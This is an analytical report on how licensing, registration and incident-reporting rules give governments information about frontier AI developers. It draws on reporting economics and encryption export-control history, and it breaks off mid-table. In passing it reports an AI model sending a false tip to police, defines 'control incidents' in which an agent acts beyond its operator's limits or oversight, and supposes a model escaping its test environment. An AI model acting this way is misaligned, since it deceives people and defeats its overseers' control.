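# Licensing and Reporting Rules as a Way for Governments to Learn Who Is Building Advanced AI

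## How a license, a registration or a report gives a government information

Licensing and reporting rules require a person or company to tell a government about an activity, either before starting it or while doing it. Banks, airlines, drug makers and power plants are all subject to them. The rules are mainly known for keeping unsafe operators out, but officials also learn from the paperwork who is active, where, and on what scale. This second use may be more pressing for advanced AI, because a company can train a powerful model in a rented data center without the public noticing. A government that first hears of the model on launch day has missed much of what it might have wanted to know.

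The kind of filing strongly affects how much a government learns and how far the duty to file pushes developers to hide, delay or rearrange their work. Officials receive a license application months before the activity begins, but they receive an accident report after something has gone wrong, from a company with good reasons to say as little as possible.

### Who has to file

Most AI licensing and reporting rules target frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. An early definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It defines them as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping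 a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition says "could" so that duties begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. But it is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, and the paper acknowledges that its wording is too imprecise for a regulation. It suggests using the amount of computation that goes into training as a first screen.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Several laws set the threshold for a duty to file at 10^26 FLOP.

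Saltmarsh, an invented company, rents 40,000 AI chips in a Texas data center and plans to train a model on them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate uses 40% of that rate.

40,000 chips × (4 × 10^14 operations per second) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

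Saltmarsh is over the reporting threshold. If it stopped after 70 days, the total would be about 9.7 × 10^25, and it would not have to report. Stopping early for that reason is lawful avoidance, but training for 100 days and reporting 70 is unlawful evasion. The measure is rough because it relies on a guess about how busy the chips are, and because it counts what goes into a model, which is only loosely tied to what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the scope to eventually cover more than compute, since good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

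### Six forms, two questions

Two questions sort the forms. Must the government answer before the activity starts? And what happens to someone who does not file?

| Form | Must the government answer first? | What happens to someone who does not file? |
|---|---|---|
| License | Yes | The activity itself is unlawful, and the government can stop it |
| General permit | No: it has already given permission to everyone who meets the conditions | If the permit requires a notice, the permission does not apply; if it requires none, nothing happens |
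| Registration | No | A penalty, and under some laws a ban on operating |
| Notification | No | A penalty for the missing message; the activity usually stays lawful |
| Periodic report | No | A penalty for each missed date |
| Incident report | No | A penalty, if the government ever hears of the incident |

Suppose the law requires a license to train. In January, Saltmarsh applies for a license for a training run it wants to begin in June. Its application lists the owners, the address of the data center, the chips, the planned compute, the purpose of the model, the likely customers and the security arrangements. Officials get this information five months before the planned start, but it describes a plan and includes no test results, because the model doesn't exist yet.

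A license to *deploy* a model widely would give the government test results but no advance notice, because the model would already exist. Anderljung and colleagues worried about this gap because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, and because a developer might use it internally and never release it. They also noted that a government could license either the activity or the company. Licensing each training run would give the government a filing for every run, while licensing Saltmarsh as a company might give it one long filing and then nothing for years.

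A general permit resembles a license but can work almost as if no license were required. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016), an abridgement of a 2014 paper with the same title, places permits on a line between outright exemption and outright prohibition. Under a specific permit, which is what most people mean by a license, an activity is forbidden until the agency approves it, while under a general permit it is allowed until the agency withdraws approval. The agency issues a general permit once for a whole class of activity, without considering a particular applicant. The law professors Biber and Ruhl (2014) developed their theory of permits in reply to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had condemned permitting as a "racket" for administrative abuse. They answered that much permitting is nothing like the case-by-case haggling Epstein had in mind.

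A general permit covering Saltmarsh might allow anyone who meets a stated security standard to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. What the government learns depends on whether the permit requires a notice of intent. A company that files one describes what it plans to do and may go ahead unless the agency moves to halt it. Saltmarsh's notice would be two pages giving its name, the site, the size of the run and the start date. Some general permits require no notice, and in that case, Biber and Ruhl write, the agency has no information about who is doing the activity it regulates.

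To register, Saltmarsh files its name, owners, address and a contact, probably once, and no official considers whether it should exist. New York's AI law requires large developers to file, and several researchers have proposed national registries. (The Administrative Procedure Act, the US federal statute on how agencies make decisions, counts a "registration" as a kind of license. Biber and Ruhl ignore the label and ask whether an agency has discretion to permit something that the law otherwise forbids.) A register gives the government a company's identity and location but little information about its compute, and it becomes outdated unless the law also requires companies to update their entries.

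A notification is even narrower. It is a single message that a stated event has happened or will happen, such as "on 1 June we began a training run above 10^26 FLOP", and it is useful almost entirely for its date.

Periodic reports, filed every quarter for example, tell the government what Saltmarsh has done since it submitted its plans. The January application gave a planned figure of 1.4 × 10^26 operations; the autumn report gives the number the company actually used, who its customers were, and how the model performed in testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a similar approach. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order required the Commerce Department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" about the training of powerful models and the security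 around it. The department was also to collect information about who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model), and about the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Reporting on a schedule delays the information, so if Saltmarsh starts a run on 2 April and reports quarterly, the government learns of it in July.

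A government receives an incident report only when something goes wrong, and people disagree about what counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents broadly, to include both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants a narrower definition and would leave near misses and other minor warning signs to voluntary channels. Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 adds a category specific to AI, the "control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this as a case in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. If Saltmarsh's model did that during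 a test, the government would not learn of it under a law that covered only harm outside the company.

The forms also differ in what an official can infer when a company files nothing. If a registered company misses its quarterly report, the official can tell on the day it was due. If a company runs a large cluster without a license, the cluster is itself evidence of an offense, and a landlord or customer can ask to see the license. But a year without incident reports from Saltmarsh could equally mean that nothing happened, that the company hid an incident, or that it never noticed one.

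### The gate and the paperwork

A license lets an official refuse an applicant, and it gives the government information because the applicant has to explain itself. These two functions can be separated quite easily. The Institute for Law & AI's survey of US legal powers distinguishes between *tracking* and *licensing* AI hardware and the creation of AI systems, and some of the statutes it reviews suit one function much better than the other.

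A general permit that requires no notice gives a government legal control but no information, while an industry survey collects information without requiring companies to get approval for anything. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, the Commerce Department can compel companies to answer questions about their business. It has mostly used this power for one-off studies of industries that matter to defense. The Institute calls these studies snapshots, which is why it found the 2023 order's demand for continuing reports unusual. The studies can also be many years apart. When the Institute wrote, the department had last assessed the US artificial intelligence sector in 1994.

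The best reason to require a license, even if a government only wants to know who is doing what, is that people fill in application forms more carefully than questionnaires. Saltmarsh wants a license, and it pays for 40,000 idle chips every week it waits. It also carries the burden of proof. If its section on security is vague, the official can send the form back without having to show that anything is wrong. With a survey, the company gains nothing from a good answer, and the official has to know enough to ask the right question, spot an evasive reply and follow it up. A legal power to compel answers helps, but mostly with the questions the government thought to ask.

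*Permits to Elicit Information* (Luttmer, Zeckhauser and Kousky, 2006) proposes using permits to find out what private investors intend. Its example is New Orleans after the flood, where a government deciding how high to build a levee needs to know how much investment it will protect. Surveys and town meetings are "cheap talk", because an investor loses nothing by exaggerating. The permits can also supply information to a prediction market. The proposal is theoretical and doesn't show how any licensing office has performed. It also concerns investors who have no particular reason to hide their plans, whereas a developer that fears refusal does.

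That fear is the main weakness of the gate as a way to gather information. An applicant has good reason to give complete answers, but also to describe the project in whatever way will win approval. Saltmarsh may write "drug discovery" under purpose and leave out the defense contractor. The gate also deters some people from applying at all. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of permitting is fixed (working out which permits apply, hiring lawyers, compiling data), so it weighs most on small firms. They see some merit in this cost because it signals which activities are worth the trouble. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, disagreed and called it a tax that produces waste instead of revenue. A firm put off by the cost may give up, move, or carry on without applying, and a government trying to count developers can't tell from its files which of these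 happened.

Biber and Ruhl's rule for choosing between permits depends on how much harm the activity could do and how much one instance differs from another. They favor a general permit when both are low, a specific permit when both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. One reason they give for departing from the rule is that the agency has no substantial need for new information about individual cases. Frontier training runs are few, differ a good deal and may be dangerous, so the rule would point toward specific permits. But if the government only wants to learn that the runs exist, a general permit with a notice of intent gives it the name, place, size and date at a small fraction of the cost of specific permits.

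General permits have two possible drawbacks. Critics of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which uses them widely for filling in wetlands, have complained that this made violators too hard to identify and prosecute. An agency that reads its notices closely may also be unable to keep the system simple. Biber and Ruhl warn that a court could treat a substantial review of someone's use of a general permit as a formal agency order, with all the procedure that such an order requires.

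### What the information is for

Anderljung and colleagues introduced an early term for what governments know about AI development, "regulatory visibility". They argued that regulators who do not understand the technology, its builders and their resources will aim at the wrong targets or choose rules that backfire. They listed four ways to get visibility: voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure and reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Licensing is not on the list. The paper discusses it later as a way to enforce safety standards, suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and calls its contribution to visibility "an added benefit". The paper therefore supports mandatory reporting as a way to gather information much more strongly than it supports licensing for that purpose.

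It also warns that a government file on every frontier developer, with data center addresses and security plans, would be an attractive target for theft. It recommends that the government collect only what is clearly necessary, limit how long it keeps the information, and let few people see it.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, the cyber-policy scholar Healey (2026) argues that governments demand reports of cyberattacks without first working out what actions and decisions the reports will inform. He thinks those actions and decisions should determine both the deadline and the fields on the form. Deadlines for reporting cyberattacks vary widely, and India's is as short as six hours. The same approach applies fairly easily to AI. If officials want to warn other companies that a model has broken out of its test environment, they need technical details and a phone number within hours,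 but can get the owners' names later. If they want to know how many companies can train a frontier model, a yearly report on compute and ownership is enough, and a six-hour deadline would be pointless. If they want to inspect a training run, they need to know its location before it starts.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) makes a related complaint that people in AI use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, although the three serve different purposes. Its preference for voluntary channels deserves some suspicion, since developers have an interest in narrow duties. But the distinction seems right, because engineers need to be candid to learn from each other's near misses, and they will probably be less candid in a system that helps a regulator find violations.

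### Four tests of situational awareness

Situational awareness is a government's working knowledge of who is building what. Filings can fail to supply it in four ways:

- **Coverage:** ten companies train models above the threshold, and seven file.
- **Accuracy:** Saltmarsh reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP when it used 1.4 × 10^26.
- **Timeliness:** the notice of a training run arrives after the model is on sale.
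- **Usability:** the figures come in as scanned letters, each company counting compute its own way, and nobody can add them up.

Coverage is the hardest to judge from the filings alone, because the seven reports contain no trace of the other three companies. An official needs an outside source, such as chip sales, electricity use or a tip from an employee, to know that there should have been ten. A statute can also create a reporting duty that covers nobody until a rule puts it into effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule needed to put this duty into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026.

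The accuracy of a filing depends on whether anyone can check it afterwards. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could file an honest first account, then routinely delete the logs, leaving the regulator with nothing to compare the account against. The October 2026 federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and preserved evidence, but it is voluntary.

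Hoefer describes a case of late reporting. A model that the AI company Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before the company knew there was anything to report. Even a deadline of a few hours after discovery would have informed the police only days sooner at most. Shortening the delay further would have required better monitoring inside the company, which a reporting rule can encourage only indirectly.

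Usability gets the least attention, perhaps because it is mostly a matter of forms. CISA revised its incident form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions, improve accuracy and help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. That revision changed only one form, and Healey cites the federal government's own count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents; of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three recognize or accept another agency's form. An analyst studying one attack may therefore have to piece it together from reports that nobody designed to be combined.

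## Economic theory: when a firm reports and when it hides

A company required to report can comply, stay silent and hope nobody notices, or lawfully rearrange its work so that it has nothing to report. Economists usually assume it picks the option that costs least. This assumption is crude, but it helps distinguish the costs a government can change from those it mostly can't.

### What each choice costs

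Saltmarsh, the invented company with 40,000 rented chips, is planning its training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold. It will file if

c + s ≤ p(F + s′)

Here c is the cost of preparing the filing, and s is the cost of what follows from disclosure, such as closer scrutiny or stricter rules. On the right side, p is the chance that officials discover an omission, F is the penalty for it, and s′ is the cost to the company if the same facts come out through discovery. A company that reports is certain to incur the costs on the left, while a silent company incurs F and s′ with probability p and otherwise incurs nothing.

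In an invented example, c = 0.2, s = s′ = 10 and F = 1, all in millions of dollars, and p = 0.4. Filing costs $10.2 million, while hiding costs 0.4 × (1 + 10) = $4.4 million on average, so Saltmarsh hides.

The paperwork hardly affects the decision, since filing would still cost Saltmarsh 10 if the form were free. Saltmarsh stays silent mainly because silence gives it a 60% chance of never incurring that cost. With a fine this small, the probability of detection, p, would have to reach about 0.93 before filing became cheaper.

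One remedy is a bigger fine. Any F above 15.5 would make Saltmarsh file. At F = 50, for example, hiding costs 0.4 × (50 + 10) = 24. Another remedy is a safe harbor that cuts s to 2 for companies that come forward but leaves s′ at 10 for companies that officials catch. Filing then costs 2.2 and hiding costs 4.4, so Saltmarsh files even with the fine still at 1.

But Saltmarsh can also stop training after 70 days, just under the threshold. Suppose the slightly weaker model costs it 1.5 in lost sales.

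| $ millions | File | Hide | Stay under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Fine raised to 50 | 10.2 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Safe harbor cuts s to 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Lawful avoidance is Saltmarsh's cheapest option in every case. No fine can change that, because Saltmarsh has broken no rule, and the safe harbor would have to lower s to 1.3 before filing cost as little as avoidance. The government could instead make avoidance more expensive, for instance by counting runs that feed into one model as a single run. The importance of avoidance depends on how far a company's planned run exceeds the threshold. A developer planning a run five times the threshold would have to give up most of its model to get under it, while one planning a run 5% above it would give up almost nothing. Researchers have observed firms in other fields bunching just below reporting thresholds.

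### A discount for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a safe harbor, in the sense of a reduced penalty for people who report themselves, need not weaken deterrence and saves the government money.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 companies have broken a security rule. The regulator inspects 40 of the 100 at random, at $100,000 each, or $4 million in total. It fines every offender it finds $10 million. Breaking the rule therefore costs a company an average of 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million in fines, so only companies that gain at least that much will break it.

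Now the regulator offers a fine of $4 million to any company that reports its own violation, and promises not to inspect it. Paying $4 million for certain is no worse than a 40% chance of paying $10 million, so the 20 offenders report. (A slightly smaller fine would persuade any that hesitate.) Breaking the rule still costs $4 million, so the offer doesn't encourage other companies to break it. The regulator must still inspect 40% of the 80 companies that reported nothing, or offenders would lose their reason to report. That takes 32 inspections instead of 40 and saves $800,000. Income from fines stays the same, because 20 fines of $4 million bring in as much as eight of $10 million. Offenders that dislike risk also gain, since they face a certain $4 million fine instead of a possible $10 million one.

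The discount for reporting has to match the odds of discovery. If the fine for companies that report were $6 million, none would report. If it were $1 million, all would, but more companies would break the rule. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small. They also modeled several kinds of violation, some worse than others, and found that the regulator does best to inspect most often the people who report having done nothing wrong. This is useful advice for officials reviewing AI filings, who may be tempted to spend their time on the companies that wrote the most.

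The cost of processing each report and collecting the payment can cancel out the savings. In the example, this would happen once that cost exceeded about $67,000 per report. Reporting also saves little where officials would be watching anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a police officer at the roadside, who has to stand there however many drivers confess in advance to speeding.

Reports of AI training differ from those in their model because the training is lawful. A government that wants to know about a run has no harmful act to deter, so it loses nothing by bringing s as close to zero as it can. Carefully matching the discount to the odds matters for reports of violations and of incidents that a company could have prevented.

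Kaplow and Shavell's basic model gives every offender the same chance of discovery. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, let those chances vary and found that the best scheme doesn't get every offender to report. Under the $4 million offer, a company with a 90% chance of discovery reports because it expects to lose $9 million by staying silent, while a company with a 10% chance expects to lose only $1 million and doesn't report. Such a scheme may enforce the law well, but it is less useful to a government trying to learn who is building advanced AI, because the reports come disproportionately from companies it would probably have found anyway.

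### Money spent on hiding

Inspections cost money and fines cost almost nothing to impose, so a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and fining as much as offenders can pay. Kaplow and Shavell credit this 1968 argument to the economist Gary Becker. But offenders can spend money to make discovery less likely, which Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, gave as a reason to set fines below the maximum. Malik calls this spending "avoidance", but it conceals a violation, unlike Saltmarsh's lawful decision to stop at 70 days.

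Leaving the lawful option aside, suppose Saltmarsh can rent its chips through shell companies, which costs $4 million and lowers p from 0.4 to 0.05. When the fine is $1 million, the shells aren't worth using, because hiding with them costs 4 + 0.05 × 11 = $4.55 million and hiding without them costs $4.4 million. When the fine is $50 million, the shells reduce the cost of hiding from $24 million to 4 + 0.05 × 60 = $7 million, which is less than the $10.2 million cost of filing. The larger fine therefore makes Saltmarsh hide more carefully instead of filing, and the government learns less than the first calculation suggested. The fine would have to exceed $114 million before filing became the cheapest choice again. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) describe the same mechanism in an article on optimal punishment, where tougher penalties encourage criminals to put more resources into escaping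 detection, which lowers the chance of catching them.

A safe harbor doesn't have this side effect, because with s at 2, filing costs 2.2 and the shell companies are a waste of money. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, counts this as a separate advantage of self-reporting, since people who report themselves have no reason to spend on concealment. This is probably the best theoretical argument for lowering s before raising F.

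### When everyone reports everything

A heavy fine can also produce too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) studied this problem in banks, which by law must tell the government about customers who may be laundering money.

US banks automatically report any cash transaction above $10,000, and they use their own judgment about when to file a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report. A bank can be fined for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank also can't convey on a short form how suspicious it is. In Takáts's model, a bank facing a very low fine doesn't monitor its customers. With a moderate fine, it monitors them and reports the suspicious ones. With a very high fine, it reports everyone to be safe.

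If banks report everyone, investigators have no idea where to look. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first but eventually fall back to the level they would have had with no reports at all. Society is then worse off than if it had never fined anyone, because the banks have paid for the monitoring and filing.

An office might have enough staff to read 500 reports a year and receive 10 important ones. If it receives 100 reports in total, the staff can read them all and find all 10. If it receives 10,000 and the staff read 500 at random, they will find an average of 0.5 important reports, with about a 60% chance of finding none. In Takáts's model, the limit is the cost of investigating rather than staff time, but the effect is much the same. Better sorting would help if the form asks for information that helps identify the important reports.

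A draft of the article, Takáts (2006), compares the model with US figures. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN itself complained of "defensive filing". The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is thin because much else changed in American law enforcement after September 2001.

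*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to doubt that more pressure must mean worse reports. The study compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections, using uninspected banks as a baseline. The inspected banks then filed more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can see whether a bank is thinking about its reports, which may be why inspections work better than fines that punish only omissions.

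Takáts proposed lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee, which goes against the usual advice to make forms as easy as possible, is meant to make banks consider whether a report is worth sending. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He also argued that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate crimes harder when they take them more seriously, which already raises a bank's chance of paying a fine. Raising the fine as well would push the bank to report everything.

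A notice that an AI training run has passed 10^26 FLOP resembles the $10,000 cash report in that it takes little judgment, and too few companies train at that scale to overwhelm an office with notices. Incident reports are closer to suspicious activity reports. A law with heavy fines and a vague duty to report "near misses" could easily bring in thousands of odd log entries from AI agents, and the important ones would be hard to find. Economic theory therefore gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's preference for a narrow definition, and it comes from a source with less of a stake in the answer than the Forum has.

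### The fear of stricter rules

The example put s at $10 million without saying much about where the money goes. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines how regulators get information from firms that will be harmed by providing it. Much of the harm it describes comes from stricter regulation rather than punishment. The more a regulator knows about a firm's products and technical abilities, the better it can design and justify stricter requirements. The firm can't take back information it has disclosed, and the resulting rules may bind it for years.

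Suppose Saltmarsh thinks reporting its test results would raise the chance of a new security rule by 20 percentage points, and the rule would cost it $50 million. That adds an expected 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million to the cost of filing, which is all of s, even though nobody has accused Saltmarsh of anything.

A careful company will consider every agency that might eventually see a filing, since the one that receives it may not be the one that matters most. Tobacco companies applying for patents boasted to the US Patent Office about their methods for controlling nicotine levels. The Food and Drug Administration later used those applications to argue that cigarettes were sophisticated devices for delivering a drug and therefore fell under its authority, though the Supreme Court rejected its claim to jurisdiction in 2000.

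This limits what a safe harbor can do. Waiving penalties is fairly simple, but legal liability, which federal guidance addressed in November 2026, is only one part of s. If most of the $10 million comes from fear of future rules, a promise not to punish might lower s only to $9 million, and Saltmarsh would still hide. The government could also promise not to use the reports to write rules, but that would give up one of the main reasons for collecting them.

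New rules usually fall on a whole industry, so its members share an interest in keeping quiet. Coglianese and colleagues describe this as a game between two firms. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. Neither gains by talking while the other keeps quiet, so silence lasts. But if Firm B would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because it can meet the new rule more cheaply than Firm A, then it is better off talking whatever Firm A does. Firm A expects this and talks too, because in this version it gets 4 for talking and 0 for staying silent.

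In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays resisted a ban on propellants that damage the ozone layer. One of them, S.C. Johnson Wax, then announced that it would stop using these propellants, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had little to lose because it had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for such a firm before issuing demands, and to keep its help confidential because rivals can retaliate. A former executive at a large retailer told them that competitors had tried to delay its new construction after it cooperated with regulators. Employees can also give regulators information, since their interests differ from their employer's.

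They were less impressed by compulsory reports because, as with surveys, firms rarely volunteer more than they are asked for. A missing response is easy to spot, but it is very hard to prove that a response is incomplete. They also thought applications were a poor source of bad news. The drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to sell Oraflex, and the regulator didn't catch the error before the drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States.

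US law required chemical companies to submit their studies of toxic substances, and a court could fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the Environmental Protection Agency temporarily waived the penalties, companies handed over 11,000 old studies that they had never submitted. Some said that the rules had been unclear and that they hadn't been hiding anything. This is good evidence that a government can miss many records despite threatening large fines, and that it can obtain some of them by reducing the penalties for companies that come forward. The total doesn't show how many of the studies gave the agency important information.

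### Where the assumptions fail for large AI developers

Most of these models describe many similar firms that a regulator samples at random, but frontier AI has a few very large developers that journalists, investors and governments watch closely.

For these companies, p depends on what they would be hiding. Chip sellers, landlords, power companies and employees all know about a training run on 40,000 chips. If that puts p at 0.95, hiding the run has an expected cost to Saltmarsh of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, so it files even though the fine is only $1 million. It might put p at 0.05 for a worrying test result that six employees know about. The theory therefore predicts fairly full reporting of big runs, which officials could have discovered anyway, and much worse reporting of what happens inside the company.

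Kaplow and Shavell's savings are also very small when a regulator has only five companies to watch. It can inspect all of them, so a company that admits a violation saves it only one visit. The regulator would want reports mainly because they arrive early and contain details an inspector might miss.

One firm's filing hardly affects the government's rules in a large industry, but when there are only five developers, one company's test results could be most of the case for a new rule. This makes s larger than it would be for an ordinary bank or chemical plant. Other conditions can make s smaller. If Saltmarsh expects a competitor to report the same weakness, it gains nothing by staying silent. If it already meets the standard that the rule would impose, it may benefit from its rivals having to pay to comply, which would make part of s negative.

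The simple inequality also treats the decision as a one-off, but large developers deal with the same officials for years. Coglianese and colleagues point out that such firms need regulators to believe them on other matters. A company caught hiding something loses that trust, so s′ may be much larger than s. In the starting example, filing becomes cheaper than hiding once s′ passes $24.5 million, even if the fine stays the same.

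Fines may deter firms less than the economic models suggest. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum penalty is at least as large as the harm, though their main results don't depend on this assumption. But the harm from a dangerous AI model could exceed what any company can pay. A fine of $1 million, meanwhile, is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, and a government that relies on that company's AI models may hesitate to impose a large one.

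The inequality also assumes that the company knows what it has to report. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. If the law punishes only companies that knew about an incident and kept quiet, a developer can lower its risk of punishment by monitoring its models less. Takáts's banks can't do this, because they pay the fine for a missed transaction whether or not they were monitoring.

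## The historical case of encryption export licensing

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, an American company needed the State Department's permission to sell strong encryption software abroad. Today, most companies can start selling before they send the government a spreadsheet, and many don't have to send anything. The case helps test the economic theory because officials kept asking about the same kind of product while giving up most of their power to block sales. The records of the case are also unusually frank.

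The agency that most wanted the information was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and can't easily read strongly encrypted ones.

| Period | Who filed | What they disclosed | Who received it | Could the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 1996 | Exporters | Product, buyer and destination | State Department and NSA | Yes |
| 1996–2000 | Exporters | The same, plus some development plans | Commerce Department, NSA and Justice Department | Yes |
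| 2000–2010 | Exporters and publishers of open-source code | Technical details, some sales, and web addresses of code | Commerce and NSA | Mainly for sales to foreign governments |
| 2010–2016 | Mostly producers | A company registration and a yearly product list | Commerce and NSA | Not for most products |
| 2016–2021 | Mostly producers | A yearly product list with company details | Commerce and NSA | Not for most products |
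| Since 2021 | Fewer producers, and publishers of unusual encryption code | The same list, for fewer products | Commerce and NSA | Not for most products |

### From permission to reporting

Under the first regime, encryption was on the same list as missiles and tanks. The State Department relied on the NSA for technical advice, and officials looked mainly at the length of the key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker in 1995 to try them all in days. Each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992, officials quickly approved mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but they usually refused stronger products except for buyers such as banks.

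The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this policy for Congress in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its committee found that the controls served both to slow the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial development, because a vendor that wanted to export had to explain in detail what its product could do. This is the clearest evidence that officials valued licensing partly for the information it provided. But the report describes an opportunity to learn, and what the NSA did with it was mostly secret. The committee recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

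In December 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Exporters still needed a license for every destination except Canada unless they qualified for an exception. The Justice Department, and through it the FBI, gained a say in licensing. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let police with legal authority obtain a user's key. They had to file their development plans and report their progress every six months, so for a while Commerce learned about products before they existed. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1997), officials used the information for licensing decisions.

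The biggest change came in January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals after a single technical review of each product. An exporter sent in the specifications, waited 30 days and could then ship unless officials told it otherwise. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wrote that it would use the review to put products in the right legal category, not to delay or deny sales. It kept real power to refuse sales mainly when the buyer was a foreign government, which needed a license for anything other than ordinary retail products. Many exporters also had to report their sales every six months.

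The 2000 rule was much less strict about open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. The publisher only had to send the Commerce Department the web address or a copy of the code by the time it went online, and send the same notice to a coordinator at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade.

Ten years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced most product reviews with a single registration for each company. The bureau, as the export office was by then called, compared this to a bulk license. A company answered seven questions, including whether it used unpublished encryption methods and whether it made its products abroad. It then received a registration number and could export its less sensitive products at once. By 1 February each year, it sent Commerce and the NSA a list of the products it had exported under the registration the previous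 calendar year. The list gave each product's name, model number, manufacturer, export category and legal authorization, along with a product type chosen from 49 options. Encryption chips and some other sensitive products still needed the 30-day review.

The registration lasted six years. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) abolished it and added six fields to the yearly report, covering contact details, foreign components and foreign manufacturing. The same rule ended a separate review of companies that shared certain controlled technology with foreign nationals. Officials had processed about 410 applications, approving 230, denying none and returning the rest because the applicants were ineligible or hadn't needed to apply. Commerce cited the lack of denials as a reason to use its staff's time elsewhere. That makes sense if a review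 exists only to block applications, but an agency that wanted information would also have asked what it had learned from them.

In 2021, Commerce stopped requiring yearly reports on most mass-market products and notices about most open-source code. It expected 60% fewer yearly reports, because three-quarters of them covered only mass-market products and an estimated 80% of the products in those reports used standard encryption methods (Federal Register, 2021). It expected open-source notices to fall by 80%. Publishers of code that uses "non-standard cryptography" must still send a notice. Keeping that requirement seems sensible, since the NSA can look up a published method but may know nothing about a private one. The yearly reporting requirement was still in force in August 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*.

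### What officials did with the filings

Federal agencies must periodically justify the paperwork they require to the White House budget office. In its 2009 justification for encryption filings, *Commercial Encryption Items under Commerce Jurisdiction*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that staff did not sort the filings or use them for licensing. The filings were "simply stored in the dedicated email inbox". Because nobody at Commerce read them, nobody checked whether exporters were complying. A dozen years earlier, the department had told the public that it used this kind of information to decide on licenses.

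The NSA told Commerce that its staff used the filings daily to understand what encryption products could do, who was buying them and how demand was changing. The table lists the cost of each kind of filing alongside the NSA's account of its use.

| Filing | Number in 2008 | Estimated hours of work for exporters each year | NSA's use |
|---|---|---|---|
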